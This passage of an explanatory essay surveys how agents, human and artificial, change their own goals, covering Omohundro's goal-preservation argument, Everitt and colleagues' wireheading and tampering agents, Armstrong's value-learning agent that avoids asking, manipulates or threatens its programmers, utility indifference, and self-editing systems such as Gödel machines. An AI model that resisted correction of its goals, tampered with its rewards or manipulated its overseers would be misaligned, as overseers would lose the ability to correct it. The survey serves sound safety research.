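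The obvious difference between the two cases is that Ruth wanted the treatment beforehand. One could therefore require approval both before and after a change. This would exclude the implant, but also some changes that people are right to welcome. Suppose Daniel still agrees with his church and would refuse anything that might lead him to accept his attraction to men. Over several years, conversations with friends change his mind, and afterwards he is glad they did.

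Another possible test is how the change happened. Franklin and colleagues argue that people have preferences about how their preferences form, as well as about which ones they end up with. They cite the view that hidden influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they want what they want. Daniel can remember what his friends said and reconsider it, whereas Ruth does not know about the implant. This explains the difference between them better than approval before or after the change does. But the test is incomplete, since a cult might openly describe its methods to new recruits and still leave them unable to question it.

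### Idealised selves

Some philosophers appeal instead to an idealised self, the person someone would be if they knew all the relevant facts, had plenty of time and reasoned well. On this view, Ruth's change is an improvement if her idealised self would want it for her. This test could correct for both her present ignorance and the effects of the company's implant.

It is hard to say what makes a self ideal. Franklin and colleagues point out that requirements such as full information and calm reflection are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, and they might not accept a perfectly calm version of themselves as an authority.

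Information alone may not determine what a person wants, either. Suppose two versions of Ruth eventually learn all the facts about smoking, but one starts with a year on a cancer ward and the other with a year among cheerful smokers in their nineties. They might still care about different things for the rest of their lives.

Ruth could use her present meta-preferences to choose between these versions, but those preferences may be confused or mistaken, and the idealised self was meant partly to correct them. She can't leave the choice to her idealised self without first knowing which version that is. Requiring an idealised self to approve of the process that produced it would not help much, because the company could also implant the conviction that the process had cleared Ruth's mind.

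Idealised selves may be more useful as advisers than as judges. If nearly every better-informed version of Ruth would want to be rid of the craving, she has a good reason to get rid of it, even if she cannot say which version is ideal. If these versions disagree about whether she should learn to love opera, she will have to decide for herself.

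## Whether a rational agent would change its own goals

An artificial agent that can edit its own code could replace one goal with another in a single step, but its current goals may give it strong reasons not to.

### The argument for keeping a goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the best-known case for this conclusion. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described several tendencies that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system "unless explicitly counteracted". One of them is to protect its own goals. The argument runs as follows:

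1. A rational agent takes whichever action it expects to achieve its present goal best.
2. Changing its goal is one of the actions open to it.
3. After such a change, it would act for the new goal and no longer for the present one.
4. An agent that acts for a different goal will usually achieve the present one less well.
5. So a rational agent will usually keep its goal and try to stop others from changing it.

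In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them, it will go from protecting books to destroying them. The agent can foresee this, so its love of books gives it a reason to resist the change.

The argument applies only to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. An agent that wants paperclips may stop buying steel wire if it finds a better material. Bostrom also thinks that keeping a final goal can matter more to a software agent than survival. If the agent can copy itself exactly, the copy will pursue the same goal, so the original loses little by being deleted.

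In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested the argument with decision theory and found that a weaker form of it holds. Even if an agent's desires are chosen at random, rationality biases it towards choices that preserve them, but this bias isn't enough to predict what any particular agent will do.

### Three ways to judge the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) puts Omohundro's argument in mathematical form. In its model, an agent alternates endlessly between acting and observing the result. The agent's policy determines what it does after any sequence of events. Each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can leave itself unchanged by choosing the one it already has.

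The utility function gives each step a score from 0 to 1. Later scores count for less, because the agent multiplies a score *k* steps away by γ*ᵏ*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of an action *a* is

Q(*a*) = E[*u* + γV]

Here *u* is the score for the next step, V is the value of everything after it, and E is the average over what the agent thinks might happen. The designer must still decide whether *u* comes from the agent's present utility function or the one it will have at that step, and whether V accounts for how a modified agent will behave differently. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent.

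| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Does it foresee how a modification will change its behaviour? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Either way, the result is the same | It gives itself a goal that is always met |
| Ignorant | Its present one | No | It is indifferent to modifying itself, and may do so by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | Yes | It avoids modifications that would serve its present goal worse |

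Their example of a hedonistic agent is a program that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function, by typing a command, with one that always returns 1. If γ is 0.9, a score of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. No way of playing chess can be worth more than that, so the agent types the command. It may then play terribly, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores.

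An ignorant agent assumes that it will keep following its present policy, even after an action that changes how it behaves. An ignorant Mars rover would therefore see no harm in damaging its computer by driving into a rock. In the model, this damage counts as self-modification because the rover will behave differently afterwards.

By the main theorem, if the realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, any policy it has adopted by a later step will choose an action at least as good, by the original utility function, as the one the initial policy would have chosen. The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent is about to adopt a policy that would act worse after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation some chance of happening, adopting this policy lowers its expected score. It would score higher by making the same move in the world and keeping its old policy, so an optimal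 agent never adopts the worse one.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The utility function scores what happens in the world and takes no account of whether the agent has modified itself.
- What the agent observes depends on its moves in the world and not on its modifications.
- The agent knows what each modification would do.
- Its initial policy is exactly optimal.

The agent can still modify itself in harmless ways, such as rewriting its code to run faster. It could also adopt a policy that would perform badly in some situations, as long as it never encounters them. The theorem also does not rule out a chess program tampering with the board to produce false reports of victory, because tampering changes the agent's observations and not its goal.

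Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's success is "nearly tautological", since they defined that agent as one that pursues its original utility with full knowledge of the consequences. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that Omohundro's argument requires an agent to foresee the effects of changing its goal and judge them by its current goal. An agent that doesn't do both may have no reason to keep its goal.

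### Paperclips and staples

Suppose an agent wants only paperclips. If it keeps this goal, it expects to make 10 paperclips. If it switches to wanting staples instead, it expects to make 2 paperclips before the new goal takes over completely, and 100 staples.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 10 | 2 | Keep |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Either |
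| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | Switch |

The realistic agent scores both futures by the number of paperclips, so staples are worth nothing to it. The ignorant agent wrongly predicts that it would go on making paperclips after the switch. The hedonistic agent scores each future by the goal it would have in that future. This comparison assumes that a staple is worth as much under the new goal as a paperclip is under the old one. Scoring both futures by the new goal alone would not require that assumption, because switching produces 100 staples and keeping the old goal produces none.

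Now suppose someone offers the realistic agent 15 paperclips to switch goals. Switching would then result in 2 + 15 = 17 paperclips, while keeping its goal would result in only 10. The agent should therefore stop wanting paperclips, because doing so would result in more of them. Any offer above 8 paperclips would be enough.

The terms should require the buyer to lock the 15 paperclips away where the agent can't reach them, since the agent will love staples by the time it receives them and might melt them down for wire. With that precaution, the agent could easily win a prize like the one Ruth was offered for wanting the tonic.

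This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that what happens in the world does not depend on whether the agent modifies its goal. The buyer violates that assumption by paying for the modification itself.

### Other reasons to change a goal

Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal. One is when others have preferences about the agent's goals, as in the buyer's offer. Another is when others can see the agent's goals and respond to them. For example, an agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its word could make keeping its word a final goal and let its partners check that it has. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a similar case, in which an agent deters attacks by acquiring a desire for revenge and showing it to possible attackers.

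*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) applies the same reasoning to blackmail. Suppose a rival threatens to destroy 10 of the agent's paperclips unless it hands over 4. An agent that cares only about paperclips will hand them over, because losing 4 is better than losing 10. But it could first rewrite its utility function so that giving in to blackmail counts as a further loss of 10. Giving in would then count as a loss of 14, so it would refuse. A rival who can see this has nothing to gain from the threat.

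However, if the rival cannot read the new utility function, or carries out threats regardless, the agent will refuse to pay and lose all 10 paperclips. Given its original goal, the agent should make the change only if it expects the change to prevent enough threats.

An agent may also save resources by simplifying its goals. If part of its utility function takes up a lot of memory and covers situations that will almost certainly never arise, deleting that part could help it achieve its other goals. Omohundro thinks this is unlikely to matter much.

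Finally, an agent may have a goal about its own goals. Omohundro gives the example of an agent whose utility depends on how long the utility function stored inside it equals zero. This agent would do best to overwrite the stored function with zero. Omohundro calls this example "very obscure", but Bostrom gives a more familiar one, an agent whose final goal is to be motivated by compassion. Ruth's wish to lose her craving is also a goal of this kind. The theorem excludes such goals because it assumes that an agent's utility function does not depend on the agent's changes to itself.

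Besides influencing her choices, Ruth's craving makes her irritable and distracts her from work, even when she doesn't smoke. In the model, a goal has no such side effects, so the agent could not benefit from getting rid of one just because having it is unpleasant. People therefore have reasons to change their wants that an ideally rational machine might lack.

### Preferences that shift as time passes

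An agent may disagree with its later self even if nobody has tampered with its goals. Miller and Yampolskiy describe an agent that values a reward *t* days away at 1/(1 + *t*) of its full value. On Monday, it considers a choice it will face on Tuesday, between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. The 16 is one day away and worth 16 ÷ 2 = 8, while the 30 is two days away and worth 30 ÷ 3 = 10, so the agent wants its later self to wait. But on Tuesday, the 16 is worth its full 16, while the 30 is still a day away and worth only 15, so the agent takes the 16.

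Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that a reward *t* days away is worth δ*ᵗ* times its full value, where δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The relative value of two future rewards then stays the same as they get closer. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that the economic definition of rationality does not require this formula, and that most other ways of discounting the future make an agent's earlier and later selves disagree.

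On Monday, an agent that can edit itself could solve the problem by replacing 1/(1 + *t*) with 1/(1 + *t* + *m*), where *m* is the number of days since the edit. On Tuesday, *m* is 1, so the 16 is worth 16 ÷ 2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30 ÷ 3 = 10. The agent waits for the 30, as it wanted to on Monday.

This is an exception to Omohundro's argument, because the agent changes its utility function to preserve its priorities. If it had kept the old function, its ranking of the two rewards would have reversed. Whether the agent has changed its goal depends on whether the goal is the utility function or the ranking it had on Monday.

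Miller and Yampolskiy also give reasons why an agent might leave the formula alone. It might find it easier to constrain its later self, like a person who promises to pay a roommate $1,000 if they haven't tidied their bedroom by tomorrow. It might even make its later self less intelligent or less well informed, so that following the earlier plan would seem safer to that self. The new formula would also cause a problem for an agent that expects to travel close to the speed of light, because the formula depends on elapsed time, which clocks moving at different speeds measure differently.

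### Agents that are still learning their values

Designers may not want an agent to keep its first goal forever, because they may have described the goal badly or may want the agent to learn what people value as it works. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent would resist having a mistaken goal corrected, and that it might modify itself so that it no longer learns.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows how an agent's present values can distort its learning, which he calls motivated value selection. His example, based on a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, is an agent that is unsure whether it should bake people cakes or kill them, and thinks each is equally likely to be right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and before acting it can ask its programmers which they want. Whether it asks depends on how it scores the outcomes.

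| Values used to score what it will do | Answer it expects | Score if it asks | Score if it does not ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its present values | Cake or death, equally likely | 1 | 1.5 |
| The values it will have at the time | Cake or death, equally likely | 2 | 1.5 |
| The values it will have at the time | Certainly cake | 1 | 1.5 |

If the agent does not ask, it causes three deaths. It still gives a one-in-two chance that causing death is right, so the score is ½ × 3 = 1.5. In the top row, the agent judges even its future actions by its present, evenly divided values. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now scores at ½. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now scores at 1.5. The average is 1, so it prefers not to ask. Judging the future by present values protected the realistic agent's goal, but here it stops an agent from finding out what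 its goal should be.

The agent does better in the middle row because it scores 1 for one cake if cake turns out to be right and 3 for three deaths if death does, an average of 2. But the problem returns if it already knows the answer will be "cake". Asking would then commit it to baking one cake, for a score of 1, while not asking lets it keep giving some credit to death. Similarly, a smoker may avoid her doctor because she knows he will tell her to quit.

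Such an agent could still ask people questions. Armstrong suggests that it could ask when they are tired, word the questions to get the answers it prefers, or bribe and threaten whoever answers.

His first remedy is a rule that he calls "conservation of expected ethics". If C(*u*) means that *u* is the correct utility function, the rule requires that, for every action *a*,

E[P(C(*u*) | *a*)] = P(C(*u*))

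The agent's actions must not change the probability it expects, on average, to assign to *u* in the future. It can still learn, since a probability of ½ may rise to 1 or fall to 0. But if it already knows that the answer will be "cake", it must value cake now.

The rule needs strengthening because an agent that follows it can still have a motive to avoid learning. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and only one of the other, but does not yet know which is harder to make. It expects someone to say that the harder one is the right choice. On average, this news makes neither cake nor death more likely to be right, so it satisfies the rule, but it would reduce the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact, including which option is harder. He does not know how to build an agent that meets this condition, and he suspects that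 the condition may be too strict to be useful.

### Making an agent indifferent to a change

Armstrong's other remedy is to compensate the agent for changing. Let *u* be its present utility function and *v* its next one. He imagines that the signal to change has a tiny chance of being blocked. If it gets through, the agent's overall utility U becomes

U = *v* − E(*v* | the change happens) + E(*u* | the change is blocked)

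plus any constants left over from earlier changes. In the example of paperclips and staples, the agent expects 100 staples if it changes and 10 paperclips if it does not. After the change, its utility is the number of staples, minus 100, plus 10. The expected total is 10, exactly what it would have been without the change. The agent therefore has no reason to prevent the change or to bring it about. The adjustment works like a buyer who offers exactly 8 paperclips, except that the compensation is only a number in the agent's utility function.

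The agent pursues only paperclips before the change and only staples afterwards. It can still resist changes made through any route its designers have not approved.

A drawback of indifference is that the agent would destroy enough wire for a million staples to gain one extra paperclip today, even if it knew that it would love staples tomorrow. The formula subtracts however many staples the agent expects to make, so the agent doesn't currently count losing them as a loss. Armstrong accepts that this behavior follows from indifference and concedes that it may be undesirable.

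The agent also has no motive to maintain the mechanism that updates its values, and it might build other agents that lack this mechanism. Designers could add a desire to learn, but the agent would no longer be indifferent. Armstrong thinks designers could at least calculate the effect of adding this desire.

### Whether reflection could overturn a final goal

All of these reasons for changing a goal come from a goal that the agent already has. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent could reject even its final goal because of what it learns about the world. He calls the view he opposes the "finality argument" because it implies that the final goal an agent starts with will never change.

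People sometimes abandon a political cause for their families, or the reverse, and this looks like a change in their final goals. Defenders of the finality argument reply that evolution has left people with competing motives, so they had no final goal to begin with. Totschnig thinks this is right in some cases, but he thinks people also reorient their lives because they have come to see value differently.

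His main objection is that an agent's goal depends on its understanding of the world, starting with what the goal means. Suppose an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has used up all the paper and everyone who might use paperclips. Totschnig credits Steve Petersen with asking whether the bent wires it keeps making would still count as paperclips. A technical definition would not settle the question for good, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may prove mistaken. For example, a goal written in terms of phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off, would baffle us now.

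This is a good reason to doubt that designers can predict what an agent will eventually do, but weaker evidence that the agent would give up its goal. If the agent decides that bent wires are useless without paper, it is still trying to make paperclips and has learned more about what they are. Totschnig says that for practical purposes the agent is deciding for itself what its goal will be, but defenders of the finality argument can reply that it is only interpreting the goal it has.

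Totschnig also argues that the agent would come to question whether its goal is worth pursuing. A general intelligence would understand that goals are supposed to serve some value or principle. If it found nothing to justify making paperclips, it would look for a better goal. He thinks this should happen whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or an agent's own will.

Bostrom replies that an agent could be highly intelligent while pursuing almost any goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them, an agent might lack whatever is needed to grasp them and still be extremely good at making paperclips. It might also understand that its goal has no justification and not care. Scanlon accepts that exercise would be good for him without wanting to do any,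 and a machine could similarly accept that other things are good while wanting only to make paperclips.

The Ethics Blog (2022), a research-ethics blog from Uppsala, also suggests that Totschnig may be projecting human self-images onto AI. He criticises others for imagining future AI as a more powerful version of today's narrow machines, but he imagines it as a self-critical person. This doesn't show that he is wrong, since people were the only examples of general intelligence he had. But people questioning their own goals is weak evidence that every intelligent agent would.

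Dennis (2020) disagrees with both sides in a published response, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*. She points out that no agent can predict the results of its actions perfectly, because a perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world. An agent might therefore change its utility function by mistake. Real agents also take shortcuts, such as settling for an action that is good enough, and might sometimes choose to change their utility functions as a result. Only the deliberate changes could be second-order control, since the accidental ones are more like the flu that put Ruth off tobacco.

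Dennis also doubts that an agent needs to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. She imagines an agent that makes paperclips to serve humanity and switches to making something else once there are enough. Its final goal never changes, but most people would probably say that it was deciding for itself.

### What the disagreement is about

Little of this debate is about whether an agent could rewrite its goals. Everitt and colleagues assume that it can make any modification at any time, and their theorem still predicts that it will keep its goal. Dennis instead questions whether an agent with an imperfect picture of the world could keep its goal even if it wanted to.

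Part of the disagreement is about what it means to have a goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent can drop a goal without making a mistake about means and ends. The agent takes the means to achieve the goal while it has it, and no longer has to once it has dropped it. They claim only that dropping a goal would not be irrational in this sense, not that agents will do so.

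A critic in the online debate about *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the desire overnight and never finish. The critic says she is irrational if she decides not to press it, because when she decides, she still wants the wall to be blue and her choice will prevent that.

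The critic seems right if Marian's goal is for the wall to be blue. A half-white wall would not meet that goal, even if she has lost interest and no longer minds. If her goal is only to do whatever she wants at the time, she has no reason to press the button. Another participant in the debate puts this distinction in symbols. One agent maximises the sum of V₀(*s*), which scores every future state *s* by the agent's initial values. A second maximises the sum of V*ₜ*(*s*), which scores each state by the agent's values at the time. The second agent would give itself goals that are easy to meet, as the hedonistic chess program would.

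Most of people's important desires seem to be for particular outcomes, not merely for the feeling of being satisfied. Ruth, for example, wants her children to be well, so she would refuse a pill that would painlessly stop her caring about them, even though she would have no regrets afterwards.

The disagreement can also be about what "final" means. If an agent gives up paperclips because it has come to value fairness, defenders of the finality argument can say that fairness, or whatever led the agent to it, was its final goal all along. They could say the same about any change, just as Schopenhauer could explain any reformed miser without admitting that character changes. The claim that final goals never change would then be true by definition, and would not help anyone predict what an agent will do.

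The remaining dispute is about motive. Totschnig expects an agent that finds no justification for its goal to lose interest in it, while Bostrom thinks the agent could recognise the lack of justification and still pursue the goal. The answer depends on how the agent's judgements about its goals affect what it does, so neither the definition of a goal nor the theorem settles it. A designer could make the agent drop any goal it can't justify, or could keep such judgements from affecting its behaviour.

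## Designs for artificial agents that revise their own goals

Engineers have built several kinds of systems that change their own rewards or code, and have sketched others that would change their own values. Every such design needs a standard for deciding which changes to keep. This standard may be a score, a proof, a written document or the agent's own reasoning, and some designs let the agent alter the standard too.

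### An outer objective that tunes an inner reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get more reward, a number it receives as it acts. The theory takes this reward as given. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward an agent ought to have, and drew a comparison with animals. Evolution favours animals that reproduce, but hunger, thirst and curiosity drive their behaviour from hour to hour.

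They therefore separated fitness, the outer standard of success, from the inner reward that the agent learns from. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward function *r* that makes

E[F(*h*)]

as large as possible. Here *h* is the whole history of an agent that learns from *r* in some environment, F(*h*) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over the environments the agent might face.

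Singh and colleagues found in a simulation that an agent can achieve higher fitness when its reward differs from fitness itself. Their agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned it no fitness, but it could not eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, the best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and only −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. The agent therefore did best when it had a reason to avoid thirst for its own sake, although thirst did not count towards fitness. Agents with too strong an aversion to thirst stayed well watered but had low fitness.

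Sorg, Singh and Lewis make the general point in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that a designer can gain by giving a limited agent goals that differ from the designer's own. An agent with unlimited foresight would not need this help, because it would work out that it had to drink in order to eat.

Trying thousands of reward functions one by one is slow. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used a faster method called meta-gradient learning. A neural network with adjustable numbers η produces the inner reward, and the agent's policy has adjustable numbers θ. The method works as follows:

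1. The agent starts a "lifetime" with a random policy and a random task.
2. It acts, and adjusts θ to get more of the inner reward.
3. After several such adjustments, the method calculates how a small change in η would have changed θ, and how that would have changed the agent's lifetime score on the designer's own reward.
4. It moves η slightly in the direction that raises this score.
5. It repeats these steps over many lifetimes, until η settles.

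The third step multiplies two rates of change. Suppose the agent's probability of entering new rooms rises by 0.2 for each unit of inner reward for entering them, and its lifetime score rises by 50 points for each unit of that probability. The score then rises by 0.2 × 50 = 10 points per unit of inner reward, so the method raises that reward a little.

In one test, an invisible goal stayed in the same place for the 200 episodes of a lifetime but moved between lifetimes. A useful inner reward had to draw the agent to places it had not yet visited until it found the goal, and back to the goal after that. Zheng and colleagues found that learned rewards could do both. These rewards also carried over to agents with different controls better than learned policies did, because a reward specifies what to achieve rather than how to act.

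More recently, *DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) uses meta-gradients to tune the entire rule by which agents learn, but the rewards still come from the environment. In *A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization* (2026), a supervising agent sets how heavily costs and broken constraints count against the agents that do the work.

In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write rewards for another model by combining ready-made measures arithmetically. In a household simulation, *g*₁ is 1 if the task succeeds, and *g*₂, *g*₃ and *g*₄ score the early, middle and late steps. The reward *g*₁ + *g*₂ × *g*₃/2 − *g*₄/3 gives 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25 to a successful attempt that scores 0.5, 1 and 0 on its three stages. A separate copy of the second model trains on each proposed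 reward, and the first model learns from how often those copies succeed on tasks held back for checking. On kinds of task absent from training, the second model succeeded 65.0% of the time with the reward found this way, against 29.7% when it was rewarded only for success.

The model that receives the new reward does not choose it. Its goals change, but not because it wanted them to, just as Ruth's do when flu puts her off tobacco. One could count both models as parts of a single agent that revises its own rewards, but that agent still could not change the ready-made measures or the test of success.

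### Programs that edit themselves

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that can rewrite all of its own software. He called it a Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work involved formulas that refer to themselves. The machine starts with a utility function, an ordinary problem-solving program, and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its utility function, and whatever its designer knows about the environment.

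The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

*u*(make this rewrite now) > *u*(keep the present code and go on searching)

where *u* is expected utility. When it finds such a pair, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

The right-hand side of the inequality keeps the machine from accepting the first improvement it finds. Suppose a rewrite would raise the machine's expected utility from 10 to 12 but prevent it from ever finding a better one. If continuing the search has an expected utility of 15, the machine cannot prove that the rewrite is the better choice. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows from this comparison. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher expected utility than continuing to search for an alternative.

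The machine may replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one. It would therefore accept the earlier offer of 15 paperclips for switching to staples, provided it could prove that the buyer would pay. Schmidhuber also notes that if the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and so lose the ability to revise itself.

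Schmidhuber writes that all the "meta-levels" of this system collapse into one. The machine does not need a second program to approve how it rewrites itself, and a third to approve the second, because a proof in favour of one rewrite already accounts for all the later rewrites it will lead to. This resembles the single body of desires in which any desire can bear on any other, except that here every judgement is based on one utility function.

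The demand for proof is also the machine's main weakness. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so the machine must pass over some changes that would help it. Even ordinary changes can be hard to prove useful in practice. A new testing tool might help a coding agent, as its programmer expects, or it might confuse the agent, and no known set of axioms can prove which will happen.

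Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system consists of a language model and the code around it, which gives the model its tools and its way of working. It starts with one coding agent and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well on programming tests and have produced few working offspring.
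2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at the tests and proposes an improvement to itself.
3. It writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent that scores worse than its parent can stay in the archive, because it may lead to a good agent several generations later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of one set of programming tasks, up from 20.0%. The system also did better than variants without the archive or without self-improvement.

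Zhang and colleagues chose programming tests because an agent edits itself by programming, so getting better at programming should also make it better at editing itself. The design depends heavily on this assumption, since a system that learned to write better poems by the same method would not necessarily get better at rewriting itself. The underlying language model, the archive and the rule for choosing parents all stay fixed. The agents improve their methods, but no step in the procedure evaluates whether programming is worth doing, so the system modifies itself extensively without revising its goal.

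Later systems changed how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by the productivity of a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. It also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem.

Hyperagents, a system from 2026, puts the agent that does the task and the agent that edits it into one program, so the program can edit its own editing procedure (described in Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026, *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains in several domains. Those gains are in task performance, so some measure of performance presumably still determines which edits count as improvements.

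An agent that can revise how it changes its goals has less control over them than it might seem, because it may still judge every method by the same standard. Ruth, for example, might give up avoiding cafés and try medication because avoidance has not worked. She would have changed her method, but she would still judge both methods by whether they weaken her craving.

### The layers of a language model's guidance

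A language model's goals are spread across its prompt, training documents and weights, and the model may be able to change one of these without affecting the others.

The prompt is the easiest part of an agent to change. An agent that keeps its instructions in a file can rewrite them if it has permission, and the new text will guide it from the next time it reads the file. Liang and colleagues gave a coding agent a file containing a short statement of values, some safety rules and a pointer to its task. One version of the values told it to prefer bold changes to cautious ones. The agent worked in separate sessions, and only the code, tools and notes it saved carried over from one to the next. In the main experiments, the surrounding program restored the original values and safety rules before every session, so any edit the agent made to them would not have lasted. It could still have influenced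 its later sessions through its notes.

A constitution is also a text, but after training it affects a model's behaviour through the weights. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup et al., 2026) describes the two stages of Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on written principles. The model first learns from answers that have been revised according to the principles. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that fit them, using the constitution in place of human ratings. If someone deletes a sentence from the document after training, the model's behaviour stays the same until somebody trains it again.

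When a model writes the criticisms and revisions used to train it, it produces some of the data that will change its weights. It might, for example, interpret a principle about kindness as a reason to soften bad news, and later versions would then be more inclined to soften it. The model therefore influences its future dispositions, but this would be second-order control only if it revised its answers in order to become gentler, and not just because a gentler answer seemed to fit the principle.

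People decide what the constitution contains, and Beltoff and colleagues want a broader public to help. They propose marking each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open, and recording minority versions beside the main text. A model trained on such a document would have more than one standard to draw on, but whoever trained or deployed it would still decide what to do with a contested provision.

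The AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Anthropic hopes that Claude will, on reflection, endorse the values described there as its own. It also acknowledges that training on the document helps to produce this endorsement, so the endorsement is not strong evidence that the values are right. The same difficulty arose with changes that cause people to approve of them, such as the tobacco company's implant. Anthropic does at least tell Claude where its approval came from, which the tobacco company never did for Ruth.

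Changing a model's weights directly requires training, and most models don't have access to the systems that do it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent like theirs could one day rewrite the scripts that train its underlying model, but they left this out because of the cost. A model could also revise its successor's goals by advising the engineers who train the successor. Suppose engineers ask a model what training objective would make a more ethical model, train a new model on its answer, ask the new model the same question, and keep repeating the process. The objective may change each time. But the engineers chose to ask about ethics rather than profit, and the first model's training shaped the first answer.

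### Agents without a fixed metric

Some proposals drop the fixed score. A "free agent" can change what it values, as well as how it pursues it, through reasoning. It learns a model of the world and gives each possible state a value, which its designer sets at the start. It also learns to perform "mental" actions, such as comparing two memories or imagining a plan, because these help it get what it values. This reasoning may then lead it to change its values.

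A hypothetical delivery robot starts out valuing only speed. It learns to reason because planning saves time. After reading many complaints about noise, it concludes that letting people sleep matters too. A monitoring mechanism detects that this conclusion conflicts with the robot's habit of driving noisily through a courtyard at three in the morning. The mechanism blocks the habit, and the robot adopts a longer, quieter route as its default.

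It is doubtful that reading complaints about waking people would make a robot care about their sleep. On Bostrom's view, the robot could understand that it wakes people and not mind. The designer can solve this by building the robot so that its conclusions about value change its evaluations. But the robot did not choose to be moved by its judgements, and whether it concludes that sleep matters still depends on how it has learned to reason.

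The robot also developed its habits of thought while it cared only about speed, so it would have kept those that led to quick deliveries. If it found that dwelling on other people's complaints slowed it down, it might have stopped doing so long before it reached any conclusion about sleep. In a very simple world, it would never need to reason and so would never revise anything, and if it learned only from the writings of a cult, it would probably reason like a member. Supporters of free agents hope that knowledgeable ones would come to agree, for example, that suffering is bad. But that is a prediction about agents that so far exist only in outline, and an agent with slightly wrong starting values might reason its way to much worse ones.

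Human wanting suggests another alternative to a score. A woman who wants a beautiful garden could not write down a formula for one, but her want is definite enough to guide her for decades. She uses what she learns about soil and shade to pursue it. She interprets it sensibly, so she does not dig up her neighbour's lawn to extend the garden. She is also open to revising it, and after a trip to Japan she may decide that her idea of a beautiful garden had too many flowers. People can sometimes choose to take on a want like this, as Nadia did with painting.

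An artificial agent could hold its goals provisionally and let people correct them. This becomes difficult when a correction would end all further correction, as when an owner tells the agent to ignore everyone from now on. The agent stops being open to correction whether it obeys or refuses, because refusing means rejecting a correction. One suggestion is that it should warn the owner and then obey. Another difficulty is that features that occur together in human wanting may occur separately in a machine. A program could keep the goal of a beautiful garden through every upgrade and still interpret it as a request for as many roses as possible.

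The table compares the main designs.

| Design | What it can change | What selects the change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned inner reward | The reward the agent learns from | Lifetime score on the designer's reward | The designer's reward |
| Gödel machine | All its software, including its utility function, and it may add to its hardware | Proof of improvement by its current utility function | No part of its software |
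| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools and way of working | Programming tests, and whether it can still edit code | The tests, the language model and the rules of the archive |
| Hyperagents | Its way of working and its editing procedure | Probably performance on tasks | Probably the measure of performance |
| Model trained on a constitution | Some of its own training data | Feedback based on the constitution | The constitution, until people revise it |
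| Free agent | The values it gives to outcomes | Its learned reasoning | The link from its conclusions to its values |

### The objection that the agent never chose its standard

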